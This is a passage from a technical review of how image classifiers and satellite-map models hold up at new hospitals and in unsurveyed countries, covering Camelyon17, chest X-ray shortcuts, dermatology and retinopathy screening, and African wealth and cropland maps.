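The first term is precise but may be biased, and the second corrects the bias. The DenseNet predicted 33.9% tumour on average at the unseen hospitals, where the true share was 50%. Suppose a random sample of 100 labelled patches contains 54 with tumour, and the model's average prediction for the sample is 37%. The labels alone give an estimate of 54%. The combined estimate is 33.9% + (54% − 37%) = 50.9%. It is lower because the model's average prediction is higher for the sample than for all patches, which indicates that the sample contains more tumour than usual.

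The method works well only if the model's errors vary less than the labels, which may not be the case at a new hospital. On Camelyon17, the basic method was less accurate at several sample sizes than using the labels alone. Vadlamani and colleagues therefore first adapt the model to the new site, using the same labels.

1. They divide the labelled patches into equal parts.
2. For each part, they learn a correction to the model's predictions from all the other parts.
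3. They apply the corrected model to the unlabelled patches and to the part they left out, and compute the estimate above.
4. They average the results and choose how much weight to give the original predictions and the correction. If neither is useful, both weights can fall to zero, which leaves the ordinary average of the labels.

The second step matters because a correction fitted and checked on the same patches would seem more accurate than it is.

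With 100 labels, the full method reduced the mean squared error on Camelyon17 by 28%, about the same reduction as labelling 39 more patches. Its 95% interval was 22% narrower than with labels alone, or roughly ±8 points instead of ±10. The older version, which only tunes the weight of the original predictions, narrowed the interval by 12.5%. Across Camelyon17 and a satellite dataset on poverty, the intervals contained the true value in 88% to 99% of trials, so some fell short of the nominal 95%.

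These figures are for the share of tumour, not the model's accuracy. The same formula can estimate accuracy if Y records whether the classifier was right and f is its confidence. The first term is then the average confidence, and the labelled patches correct it for overconfidence. The study's gains may not carry over to that use. The study drew its labelled patches from the same few slides as the unlabelled ones, so its intervals do not cover uncertainty about new patients.

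### An auditing agent

Another approach is to imitate a new site before any of its images are available. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) presents ModelAuditor, a program based on a large language model. A user supplies a classifier, some images like those it was trained on, and a description of where it will be used. Two copies of the language model debate which scores and which image changes suit that setting. The program then tests the classifier on hundreds of altered versions of the images and writes a report with advice on retraining. An audit takes under ten minutes and costs less than half a dollar.

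Kuhn and Buettner trained four types of network on Camelyon17 and tested them on a held-out fifth hospital, where the AUROC was 7% lower on average. Retraining with the stain and tissue alterations that ModelAuditor suggested recovered up to 15% of the loss, more than a standard set of automatic augmentations did. The audit therefore found a relevant weakness, but retraining left most of the loss in place.

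In a second test, ModelAuditor examined a well-known melanoma classifier for use with smartphone photographs. A modest change in brightness lowered the classifier's sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. According to ModelAuditor's written report, the classifier would miss one in three melanomas under typical clinic lighting, but a sensitivity of 0.47 means it misses more than half. Users should therefore check the measurements behind such a report as well as its summary.

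Simulated changes can show that a model is fragile, but they cannot predict its accuracy at a particular hospital because nobody knows beforehand which changes will occur there or how large they will be.

### Published scores from mismatched splits

A developer may also want to rely on published results, but papers do not always use the name Camelyon17 for the same data. All three rows below refer to the official WILDS split.

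| | Training patches | Validation patches | Test patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official split | 302,436 | 34,904 | 85,054 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 302,436 | 69,137 | 78,301 |
| Pei and colleagues | 302,436 | 34,038 | 119,480 |

The official split also has 33,560 in-distribution validation patches. No combination of its parts gives any of the four deviating numbers.

*Causally Guided Gaussian Perturbations for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Medical Imaging* (Pei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes all 119,480 test patches as coming from the fifth hospital, which has only 85,054. If the total is correct, at least 34,426 of the patches, or 29%, come from other hospitals. A model with 93.2% accuracy on those patches and 70.3% at the fifth hospital would score 76.9% on the mixture, 6.6 points higher than at the fifth hospital alone.

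Their method beat the FeAT results by 1.5 to 6.3 points, but they copied those results from the paper that introduced FeAT instead of running it on their own test set. The difference in data could therefore explain the whole lead. They may also have used the official files and reported the wrong sizes, in which case the comparison is valid.

Zhang and colleagues list 362,538 training images for FMoW, almost five times the official 76,863. But their accuracy with ordinary training, 52.3%, is close to the 53.0% that Koh and colleagues reported, which suggests that the error may be in the description rather than in the data they used. Comparing accuracies cannot show whether they used the official split for Camelyon17, because their network started from pretrained weights and the 2021 baseline did not. Kuhn and Buettner also cite the WILDS split but describe four training hospitals, where the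 official split has three. If they trained on the validation hospital too, their networks had an easier task than the official one.

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation rather than better algorithms. To compare a new method with ordinary training on Camelyon17, researchers therefore need to run both on the same patches, with the same starting weights and augmentation, and report how many patches came from each hospital.

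## Clinical image classifiers in use at new sites

The benchmarks test a network by itself, on images that researchers have selected and labelled. In a clinic, the network is part of a product with a fixed threshold for raising an alarm. Staff take the pictures under local conditions, and a doctor or nurse acts on the result. Studies outside the benchmarks have found large drops in performance at new sites for classifiers of chest X-rays and skin photographs, but steady performance for one widely used eye-screening system.

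### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained DenseNet-121 networks on chest X-rays. They had 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a group of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The table gives the AUROC for each combination of training and test images.

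| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the two sets together, but only 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images when tested on each separately. The combined score is higher because recognising the hospital helps to predict the diagnosis. The drop of 0.116, to 0.815 in Indiana, therefore overstates how much worse the network performs at a new site.

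In the joint test set, about 92% of the images with pneumonia come from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it come from NIH. A model that ranked images only by hospital, with Mount Sinai above NIH, would correctly order 0.92 × 0.80, or 74%, of the pairs made up of one image with pneumonia and one without. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, so they tie, and each tie counts as half a correct ranking. The model's AUROC would therefore be about 0.86, which is also what Zech and colleagues measured for such a rule.

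The jointly trained network scored no lower in Indiana (0.815, 95% interval 0.745 to 0.885) than it did at single hospitals, but this comparison is imprecise because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia. Comparing the networks trained at one hospital on the same images gives a better measure of the effect of a new site. The NIH network scored 0.107 lower than the Mount Sinai network on Mount Sinai images, and the Mount Sinai network scored 0.033 lower than the NIH network on NIH images.

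Zech and colleagues then drew training samples with 10,000 patients from each hospital and changed only how common pneumonia was at each.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, both hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

A larger difference in prevalence raised the score at the familiar hospitals and lowered it in Indiana, as in the invented example of two hospitals and a third. With 39 cases, the fall in Indiana could be partly due to chance, but the rise at the familiar hospitals is far too large to be explained by chance.

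The networks could easily identify which hospital an image came from. One did so for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, partly from the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. Training at a single hospital does not remove the risk that a network will use an image's source to predict disease. Another network correctly distinguished Mount Sinai's ward patients from its emergency patients in all 6,254 images tested. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

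### COVID-19 patients from one source, other patients from another

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took their COVID-19 X-rays from one collection and their negative X-rays from another. Any feature that distinguished the collections therefore also predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach with 408 COVID-19 images from publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Their networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

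To find out what the networks used, DeGrave and colleagues took X-rays from an infected and an uninfected patient and swapped the small letters that mark the left or right side of the body. This raised the predicted log-odds of COVID-19 for the uninfected patient by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million. In another image, moving the shoulders to the top corners multiplied the odds by about 700. These are single examples, but swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects.

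DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on the Spanish images, a more uniform source in which infected and uninfected patients came from the same region. Performance again fell sharply on the other dataset, and simpler networks showed the same drop. In the Spanish images, the uninfected patients all came from one hospital, while the infected patients came from several hospitals and a different period.

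*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks to check whether the sharpness or contrast of an image revealed the diagnosis. Both did in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither did in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain clues the paper didn't test, such as letters in the image or body position.

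A network can also do well at a new hospital by using a shortcut. In both of DeGrave and colleagues' datasets, infected patients were positioned differently from uninfected ones, so a network could use position and still pass the external test. They conclude that less than half of the networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. Adaptation with unlabelled images does not easily fix this, because a network that ignores the source of an image must also ignore whatever separates infected from uninfected patients.

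### Skin cancer on light and dark skin

Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, tested three classifiers on Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a set of 656 photographs from Stanford clinics. Most were taken with smartphones, and a biopsy confirmed every diagnosis. The researchers grouped patients by Fitzpatrick skin type, from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). The 208 images of types I and II and the 207 of types V and VI are matched by diagnosis, age, sex and date, so the two groups can be compared directly. The table gives AUROCs for separating malignant from benign lesions.

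| Classifier | Original test images | All of DDI | DDI, common diseases | DDI, types I–II | DDI, types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Network trained on HAM10000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

ModelDerm, DeepDerm and the HAM10000 network all did worse on dark skin. With about 48 cancers in each group, the difference between two of these AUROCs has a standard error of about 0.07, so only the HAM10000 network's gap of 0.15 is more than twice its standard error. For the other two, the difference is clearer in the number of cancers they found. ModelDerm found about 20 of 49 cancers on light skin and 6 of 48 on dark skin, and DeepDerm found 34 of the 49 and 11 of the 48.

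Skin tone explains only part of the drop, however. Even on light skin, the HAM10000 network scored 0.20 below its original result. It had trained only on dermatoscope images, and DDI contains rarer diseases. DDI's benign lesions are also unusually hard to recognise, because doctors biopsy harmless lesions mainly when they look suspicious. Three dermatologists who saw only the photographs had a combined AUROC of 0.72, and they too found a smaller share of the cancers on dark skin (59%) than on light skin (72%).

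Daneshjou and colleagues then continued training two of the networks on DDI images, which works much like a mixed-to-test comparison.

| Network | Types I–II, before and after | Types V–VI, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.50 → 0.74 |
| Trained on HAM10000 | 0.72 → 0.74 | 0.57 → 0.77 |

The HAM10000 network gained 0.20 on dark skin and almost nothing on light skin, so its poor result on dark skin was largely due to a lack of suitable training images. On light skin it remained far below its original 0.92, which suggests these lesions were harder to classify, although a few hundred images may also be too few to learn from. Training methods designed to improve fairness had not narrowed DeepDerm's gap.

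Bezerra and colleagues also added local images, from DDI, to the training data of their smartphone networks. Average accuracy on DDI rose from 0.57 to 0.78, but accuracy on their two Brazilian sources fell from 0.85 to about 0.80. The larger training set also included poor-quality photographs they had previously left out, which may explain the fall.

*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found an average AUROC 0.07 lower on darker skin, a smaller difference than in DDI. Performance was best in specialist clinics and worst with smartphones. The measure of skin tone, the Fitzpatrick scale, is also disputed. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026) notes that it was not designed as a general scale of skin colour, and cites doubts about whether repeated ratings agree.

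Classifiers that compete on ISIC images can lose about as much performance as those tested on DDI. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) reports that the best algorithm in an analysis of the 2019 ISIC challenge had a balanced accuracy of 82.0% on familiar kinds of images and 58.8% on a set meant to reflect the variety seen in clinics. Diagnoses absent from the training data were especially difficult.

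### Eye screening in Thailand and India

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can lead to blindness. Software can check a photograph of the back of the eye for it, so a clinic without an eye specialist can decide which patients to refer. Google's system has undergone large tests in two countries.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary-care sites in Thailand. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) sampled 4,537 patients from 45 sites after the system had screened more than 600,000 people. Both studies compared the output with specialists' grades.

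| Test | What counted as disease | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| American images, 2016 | Moderate retinopathy or worse, or swelling of the central retina | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| Thailand, 2018–2020 | Retinopathy that threatens vision | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| India, 2019–2023 | Retinopathy that threatens vision | 95.9% | 94.9% |

The definitions of disease differ between the rows, so small differences in the results mean little, but there is no sign of a drop like those on the benchmarks. In Thailand, the system also found more of the serious cases than the regional retina specialists who checked its images, whose sensitivity was 84.8%. Brant and colleagues report that all 146 patients with the most severe forms received a referral, but with a sample of that size, the true share of misses could still be about 2%.

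The good result is probably due partly to the training data, which comprised more than 130,000 images, including some from three Indian hospitals. The study's design also helped. Brant and colleagues kept only photographs on which all three graders reached a consensus, which removed some ambiguous cases, and calculated sensitivity and specificity only for photographs good enough to grade. Most of the researchers worked for Google, which developed the system.

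Other products did much worse in India. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, tested three commercial systems on 250 patients in and around Chandigarh. Sensitivity ranged from 60% to 98% and specificity from 14% to 96%. One system reported retinopathy in 89% of eyes when graders found it in 27%. Duggal and colleagues also cite a comparison of seven systems whose sensitivities ranged from 51% to 86%. These systems were tested on the same patients with the same cameras, so one product can work well at a new site where another performs very badly.

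The best of the three systems had a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 96% in the earlier test. Its developer then revised it, and it went into use at a community health centre. Duggal and colleagues report a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 64.7% there, but the sensitivity cannot have been above 66%, because the software found retinopathy in 124 eyes and the graders found it in 189. The counts fit if the two figures were swapped, in which case the system performed about as well at the health centre as it had in the earlier test.

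### Photographs that the software rejects

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used Google's system at eleven Thai clinics. According to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an MIT Technology Review article about the study, the software rejected more than a fifth of the eye images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist on another day, even when the nurse thought their eyes looked healthy. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse reported screening only ten patients in two hours.

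Rejected photographs can change a system's performance more than a new camera does. In the Indian sample, Google's system rejected 20.9% of photographs, while the human graders rejected 13.1%. If healthy patients had the same rejection rate and every rejection led to a referral, the share of healthy patients correctly sent home would be

$$0.791 \times 94.9\% \approx 75\%.$$

The published specificity of 94.9% excludes these patients. Staff could reduce unnecessary referrals by widening the pupils with eye drops and retaking the photograph. The rejection rate was 32.5% for patients over 60 and 14.9% for younger patients.

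A product can also reject too few images. At the Indian health centre, graders could not read 7.3% of the eyes, often because of cataracts, but the software accepted nearly all of them. Camelyon17 and FMoW do not let a model reject images, so it must classify every one in the test set.

### Thresholds, readers and changes after installation

On DDI, the HAM10000 network had the highest AUROC of the three classifiers, but it classified most lesions as benign at the threshold chosen on its original data. Zech and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a new threshold for each test set that gave 95% sensitivity. A hospital needs labelled local images to do this. At that sensitivity, the jointly trained network wrongly flagged 77% of the Indiana patients without pneumonia.

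The definition of disease can affect a classifier's measured performance as much as the threshold does. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* (2025) describes a Dutch test of IDx-DR, another retinopathy system. On the same patients, the system's sensitivity for cases that need referral was 91% under one set of grading rules and 68% under another. An apparent drop in performance at a new site may come from local doctors applying different rules, even if the images look the same.

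The result also depends on how disagreements between the software and a clinician are handled. Suppose the Thai system and the retina specialists erred independently, with the sensitivities and specificities measured in Thailand.

| Rule for referral | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| The software alone decides | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| Either one can refer | 98.7% | 91.1% |
| Both must agree | 77.5% | 99.8% |

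Clinicians and software make some of the same errors, since both find blurred photographs difficult, so the actual differences would be smaller. A clinician who accepts every output adds nothing to the software's sensitivity, and one who overrules correct alarms lowers it. Some evidence suggests that the combination can work well. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports a Spanish before-and-after study of more than 42,000 patients, in which general practitioners found more cases of retinopathy with a screening tool and maintained high specificity.

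Performance can also change after installation. At the Indian health centre, agreement between the software and the graders on retinopathy rose from 0 in February to 0.71 in June, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Duggal and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the optometrist learning to take better photographs. A test in the first month would have badly underestimated the system. A new camera, a different patient population or a software update could also lower performance. Brant and colleagues sampled patients over four and a half years but pooled the results, so their figures show that average performance was good but not whether it was stable.

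### Evidence before and after approval

Regulators can ask for tests at several sites before a product goes on sale. In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous retinopathy system cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* (2026) reports that IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in its main trial, which had 900 participants at ten primary-care sites. According to Duggal and colleagues, the FDA's targets were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

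Ten sites are far more than the single test hospital in Camelyon17, but they cannot represent every clinic for which a hospital system might buy the product. The Chandigarh study also included an FDA-approved system at first, but its use in the study ended after an interim analysis found that its specificity there was too low.

Regulatory approval also depends mostly on accuracy. According to the 2020 article on the Thai clinics, neither the FDA's standards nor Europe's CE mark explicitly required a product to improve patients' outcomes. Google's system had a CE mark when the nurses had problems with rejected images and slow connections.

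In its guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices, which Brant and colleagues cite, the FDA recommends monitoring after installation, but the results are rarely published. Brant and colleagues believe theirs was the first large study of this kind for any approved eye-disease AI, and it came seven years after IDx-DR was cleared. They urge all companies to publish such data, although they acknowledge the cost. Without such data, a hospital has to rely on results from the trial sites or test the product on its own patients.

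### How well a benchmark drop predicts a clinical one

The size of a benchmark drop is a poor guide to the loss in a clinic. The 2021 Camelyon17 networks were trained on slides from only three hospitals, without varying the stain colours. A company can train on images from many more sites, reject bad images and adjust the threshold, as Google did for retinopathy. A carefully developed product would therefore probably lose less than 20 points. None of the clinical studies above used pathology slides, so they cannot confirm this for tumour detection.

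For other products the benchmark may be too optimistic. Camelyon17 has no unreadable images and leaves out differences in how common the disease is, and those differences caused the largest errors in the pneumonia study. A hospital could choose a network whose performance barely drops on the benchmark and still get many false alarms or repeat visits.

The benefit to patients also depends on whether those referred go on to see an ophthalmologist. At the Indian health centre, the software had a sensitivity of 79% for retinopathy that needs referral. Duggal and colleagues reached 28 of the 64 people referred, and only nine of those had seen an ophthalmologist. Many of the others said they had not gone because of the harvest season. If a third of referred patients attend, about 26 of every 100 people who need care will see an ophthalmologist. Raising the software's sensitivity to 100% would increase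 that number to 33, while doubling attendance instead would increase it to 53.

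## Satellite maps applied to countries without training data

Hospitals can test a classifier on their own patients before relying on it, but users of satellite maps often lack local data to test them against, because the countries that most need such maps have the fewest measurements on the ground. Koh and colleagues report that in most African countries, national surveys of household wealth or consumption are at least four years apart. Seven countries had never held one or had gone more than a decade without one. A model trained where surveys exist could use satellite images to fill these gaps, if it is accurate in countries it wasn't trained on.

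### Wealth in countries held out of training

PovertyMap-WILDS tests how well a model predicts wealth in countries it wasn't trained on, using satellite images of 19,669 places surveyed in 23 African countries between 2009 and 2016. Each image covers a square about 7 km wide and has seven wavelength bands, plus an eighth layer showing light at night. A ResNet-18 uses these images to predict an index of wealth based on what households own. With so few countries, the result could depend on which ones are held out, so Koh and colleagues use five different splits, or folds. In each fold, the network trains on about 10,000 images from 13 or 14 countries and is tested on about 4,000 images from four or five others.

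The score is the correlation r between predicted and surveyed wealth. It is 1 if plotting one against the other gives a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The last column gives the mixed-to-test control, whose training set is the same size but draws on all 23 countries.

| Test places | Training countries | New countries | New countries, trained on all 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
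| All | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Urban | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Rural | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Overall correlation barely falls in new countries, but the benchmark's stricter score, which takes the worse of the urban and rural correlations in each fold, falls from 0.57 to 0.45. Training on all the countries removes nearly all of this drop, so the new countries are not simply harder to predict. With each country as a domain, CORAL, IRM and Group DRO do no better than ordinary training on the stricter score, at 0.44, 0.43 and 0.39.

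### Why the overall correlation looks so good

Towns are richer on average than the countryside in all 23 countries. A model that recognises towns therefore gets a good overall correlation even if it cannot distinguish a poor village from a less poor one.

Let B be the variance in wealth that comes from the difference between urban and rural averages, and V the variance within each group. Suppose a model predicts both averages correctly, has a correlation of ρ within each group, and scales its predictions to minimise the squared error. Its overall correlation is then

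$$r = \sqrt{\frac{B + \rho^2 V}{B + V}}.$$

If B and V are equal, a model that only distinguishes urban from rural places (ρ = 0) has an overall correlation of 0.71. The overall correlation is 0.81 when ρ is 0.57 and 0.78 when ρ is 0.45. These variances are invented, but they almost reproduce the benchmark's results. A large fall in correlation among rural places can therefore lower the overall correlation by only 0.03 or 0.04, but an aid agency choosing between villages would be affected by the larger fall.

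Correlation also ignores errors in level. If a model makes every place in a country look richer by the same amount, r does not change. The coefficient of determination does register such errors:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Predictions in perfect order but one standard deviation too high have an r² of 1 and an R² of 0.

*A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* (Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues, 2026) describes Tempov, a newer model pretrained on three million pairs of unlabelled satellite images and fine-tuned on surveys from 34 African countries. In countries held out of training, r² stayed above 0.65, compared with 0.68 when the training data included the country. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that absolute wealth levels are harder to predict across borders. Such a map could therefore help rank districts within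 one country, but it is riskier to use it with a fixed poverty line or to compare countries. The r² is also calculated across towns and countryside together.

An old local survey does not always predict current wealth well. Zheng and colleagues calculate that wealth in Malawi's 2008 census predicted wealth in its 2018 census with an R² of 0.42. For Mozambique's 2007 and 2017 censuses, the R² was −0.71, which is worse than predicting the national average for every place. Combining the old data with a small new survey gave much better results. Starting from Malawi's 2008 census, Tempov used only 144 places from a 2016 survey to match earlier foundation models that used the whole survey.

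### How global land-cover maps are made and checked

Many more people use land-cover maps, which divide the surface into classes such as cropland, forest and buildings. Two of the best known have pixels 10 metres wide. Google's Dynamic World runs a neural network on every new cloud-free image from the Sentinel-2 satellites, about every five days, and assigns each pixel to one of nine classes. To get a map for a whole year, users take each pixel's most frequent class. The European Space Agency's WorldCover uses decision trees, whose inputs include a year of optical and radar measurements and the pixel's latitude and longitude. Hand-written rules then correct some of the errors. WorldCover's training pixels came from 141,000 locations around the world, according to *Evaluating the Role of Training Data Origin for Country-Scale Cropland Mapping* (2023).

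A good score on held-out training data does not establish how accurate such a map is, because the labelled data seldom represent the whole mapped area (Sialelli, Young and colleagues, *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products*, 2026). Validating the map requires randomly chosen sites, each with a known chance of selection, labelled by people who have not seen how the map classifies them. One validation set used for WorldCover has more than 21,000 randomly chosen sites.

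The published results vary more by class than by continent. *VoxCity* (2025) lists an overall accuracy of 76.7% for the 2021 edition of WorldCover, and the validation report for the 2020 edition gives a slightly lower 73.6% in Africa. For African cropland, however, Kerner, Nakalembe and colleagues (2023) report in *How accurate are existing land cover maps for agriculture in Sub-Saharan Africa?* that WorldCover's precision was 71.4% and its recall 50.8%, meaning the map missed about half of the continent's cropland. Dynamic World's developers reported 88.9% accuracy for crops but gave no separate figure for African countries in that comparison.

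### Eleven cropland maps in eight African countries

Kerner and colleagues tested 11 maps on 3,386 randomly chosen points in eight countries. Because so little of Mali is farmed, they divided that country by how green it is before choosing points there. At least two people examined high-resolution images of each point, taken throughout the growing season, without seeing the maps' labels.

| Country | Points | Crop points | WorldCover, precision / recall | Dynamic World, precision / recall | Mean F1, 11 maps |
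|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 573 | 36 | 0.61 / 0.34 | 0.31 / 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Malawi | 154 | 31 | 0.71 / 0.83 | 0.64 / 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Mali | 447 | 10 | 0.30 / 0.81 | 0.09 / 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Rwanda | 107 | 43 | 0.91 / 0.74 | 1.00 / 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Tanzania | 1,201 | 431 | 0.94 / 0.60 | 0.93 / 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Togo | 182 | 51 | 0.91 / 0.70 | 0.86 / 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Uganda | 233 | 26 | 0.77 / 0.43 | 0.46 / 0.28 | 0.44 |
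| Zambia | 489 | 20 | 0.61 / 0.75 | 0.77 / 0.54 | 0.58 |

WorldCover was among the best maps and Dynamic World among the worst, but both performed better in some places than in others. WorldCover missed two-thirds of the cropland in Kenya but found 83% in Malawi, and a user could not have predicted either figure from the continental average.

Where crops are rare, a map can have high overall accuracy despite these failures. A third global map, from Esri, was 97% accurate in Mali although it labelled none of the reference points as cropland. The results for Mali are very uncertain because they depend on ten crop points. The scores in all eight countries may also be somewhat too high, because Kerner and colleagues discarded every point on which the labellers disagreed, and those points were probably the hardest to classify.

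In each country, less than 0.5% of the area is cropland on all 11 maps. A single map that misses most cropland is enough to make this figure low, and several maps did. The maps also describe different years, from 2009 to 2020, and only some count orchards or fallow land as cropland. A more useful figure is the share of pixels on which the maps split five to six, which ranged from 2.9% in Mali to 24% in Rwanda.

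Maps can also have high agreement overall without agreeing on where the cropland is. In Kenya, 60.6% of pixels had the same label in every map, and nearly all of those were labeled as not cropland. When Kerner and colleagues used each map to select farmland and then averaged its greenness through the year, a common way to monitor harvests, Kenya had some of the largest differences between maps.

Among the 11 maps compared, those that combined separate models for different regions tended to do better than those from one global model. But WorldCover, which uses a single global model, had the highest average accuracy and precision. The two weaker global maps, Dynamic World and Esri's, classify single images or composites, so they cannot use the seasonal cycle of planting and harvest. That may explain their results better than their global training does.

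### Maps built on satellite foundation models

Since 2025, many mapmakers have worked from ready-made features instead of raw images. AlphaEarth, a foundation model from Google DeepMind, summarises a year of satellite and other data in 64 numbers for every 10-metre square. To make a map from these numbers, a user needs only some labelled places and a simple classifier.

This works very well within one region. In *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026), such a classifier separated cropland from other land in the US state of Maine with 93.7% accuracy, and one trained on 2023 data worked almost as well on data from 2018 onward. However, the labels came from an official US crop map, so part of that score comes from matching the map's errors.

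Goyal, Sar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Mapping*, tested crop classifiers within the US and across continents, using the F1 score averaged over crops. In US counties held out of training, AlphaEarth features reached 0.83, while the best of three small sets of hand-designed features reached 0.45. When they trained on American fields of maize, rice and wheat and tested on Indian ones, the best hand-designed set scored higher than AlphaEarth.

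| Training data | AlphaEarth, tested in India | Greenness features, tested in India |
|---|---|---|
| US fields only | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| US fields and 50 Indian fields per crop | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 50 Indian fields per crop only | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The greenness features are four numbers that describe how green a field becomes and when. In one run, the AlphaEarth classifier labelled 96% of the Indian fields as maize, regardless of which crop grew there.

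In the US data, 98% of the rice fields were in one county in Mississippi, and 96% of the wheat fields were in one county in Kansas. The classifier may therefore have learned to separate rice from wheat by recognising the landscape, much as the model in the invented hospital example recognised the stain. Predictions based only on the county, without an image, scored 0.71 on randomly held-out US fields.

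AlphaEarth had other disadvantages in India. The features for 2021 missed the first half of a growing season that began in late 2020. They were also averaged over a window of 2.56 hectares, about 17 times the size of the median Indian field, so they mostly described the surrounding land. The result therefore does not isolate the effect of crossing a border. The size of the loss also depended on the classifier, and one alternative scored 0.35 in India instead of about 0.1.

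Fifty labelled Indian fields per crop were more useful alone than combined with the American data, and Goyal and colleagues found the same in 27 of 30 comparisons across features, directions and numbers of labels. For a new country, it may be better to label a few dozen local fields per crop than to obtain a larger foreign training set.

Recent studies do not consistently report accuracy by country. The Maine study covers only one state, and *What on Earth is AlphaEarth?* (2026) reports land-cover accuracy by grid cell, which shows regional differences but does not follow national borders. Zheng and colleagues give separate scores for some countries, including Kenya and Nigeria. A single score for a whole continent, such as FMoW's for Africa, can hide large differences between countries.

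New maps can also repeat the omissions of the older maps used to train them. The features in *Democratizing planetary-scale analysis* (2026) were trained partly on WorldCover and GLAD, two of the maps in Kerner and colleagues' comparison. In the eight African countries, WorldCover missed an average of 35% of the cropland and GLAD missed 32%. Checking the new features against WorldCover would count any errors they share as correct.

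### Test places too close to training places

Nearby places resemble each other, so a test place next to a training place is an easy test. Suppose the correlation in wealth between two places d kilometres apart is

$$\rho(d) = e^{-d/50}.$$

Suppose a program ignores the satellite image and copies the wealth of the nearest training place. Its predictions will then have a correlation with actual wealth of 0.96 if that place is 2 km away, 0.37 at 50 km and 0.02 at 200 km. Randomly splitting densely surveyed places into training and test sets would make this program look excellent, although it would be useless in a country with no survey.

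The usual remedy is to divide the map into blocks and keep each block entirely in either training or test. Sialelli and colleagues advise making the blocks much larger than the distance over which a model's errors are correlated, or leaving an unused buffer between them. This choice can change which method appears best. A September 2026 study comparing embeddings with ordinary satellite features is titled *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage*.

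Someone who wants to map an unsurveyed country should test on whole held-out countries, because held-out blocks within one country don't show how well a model works in another. In the Indian crop data, testing on held-out 10-kilometre blocks lowered AlphaEarth's score only from 0.83 to 0.79, while training in the United States instead of India lowered it to 0.16.

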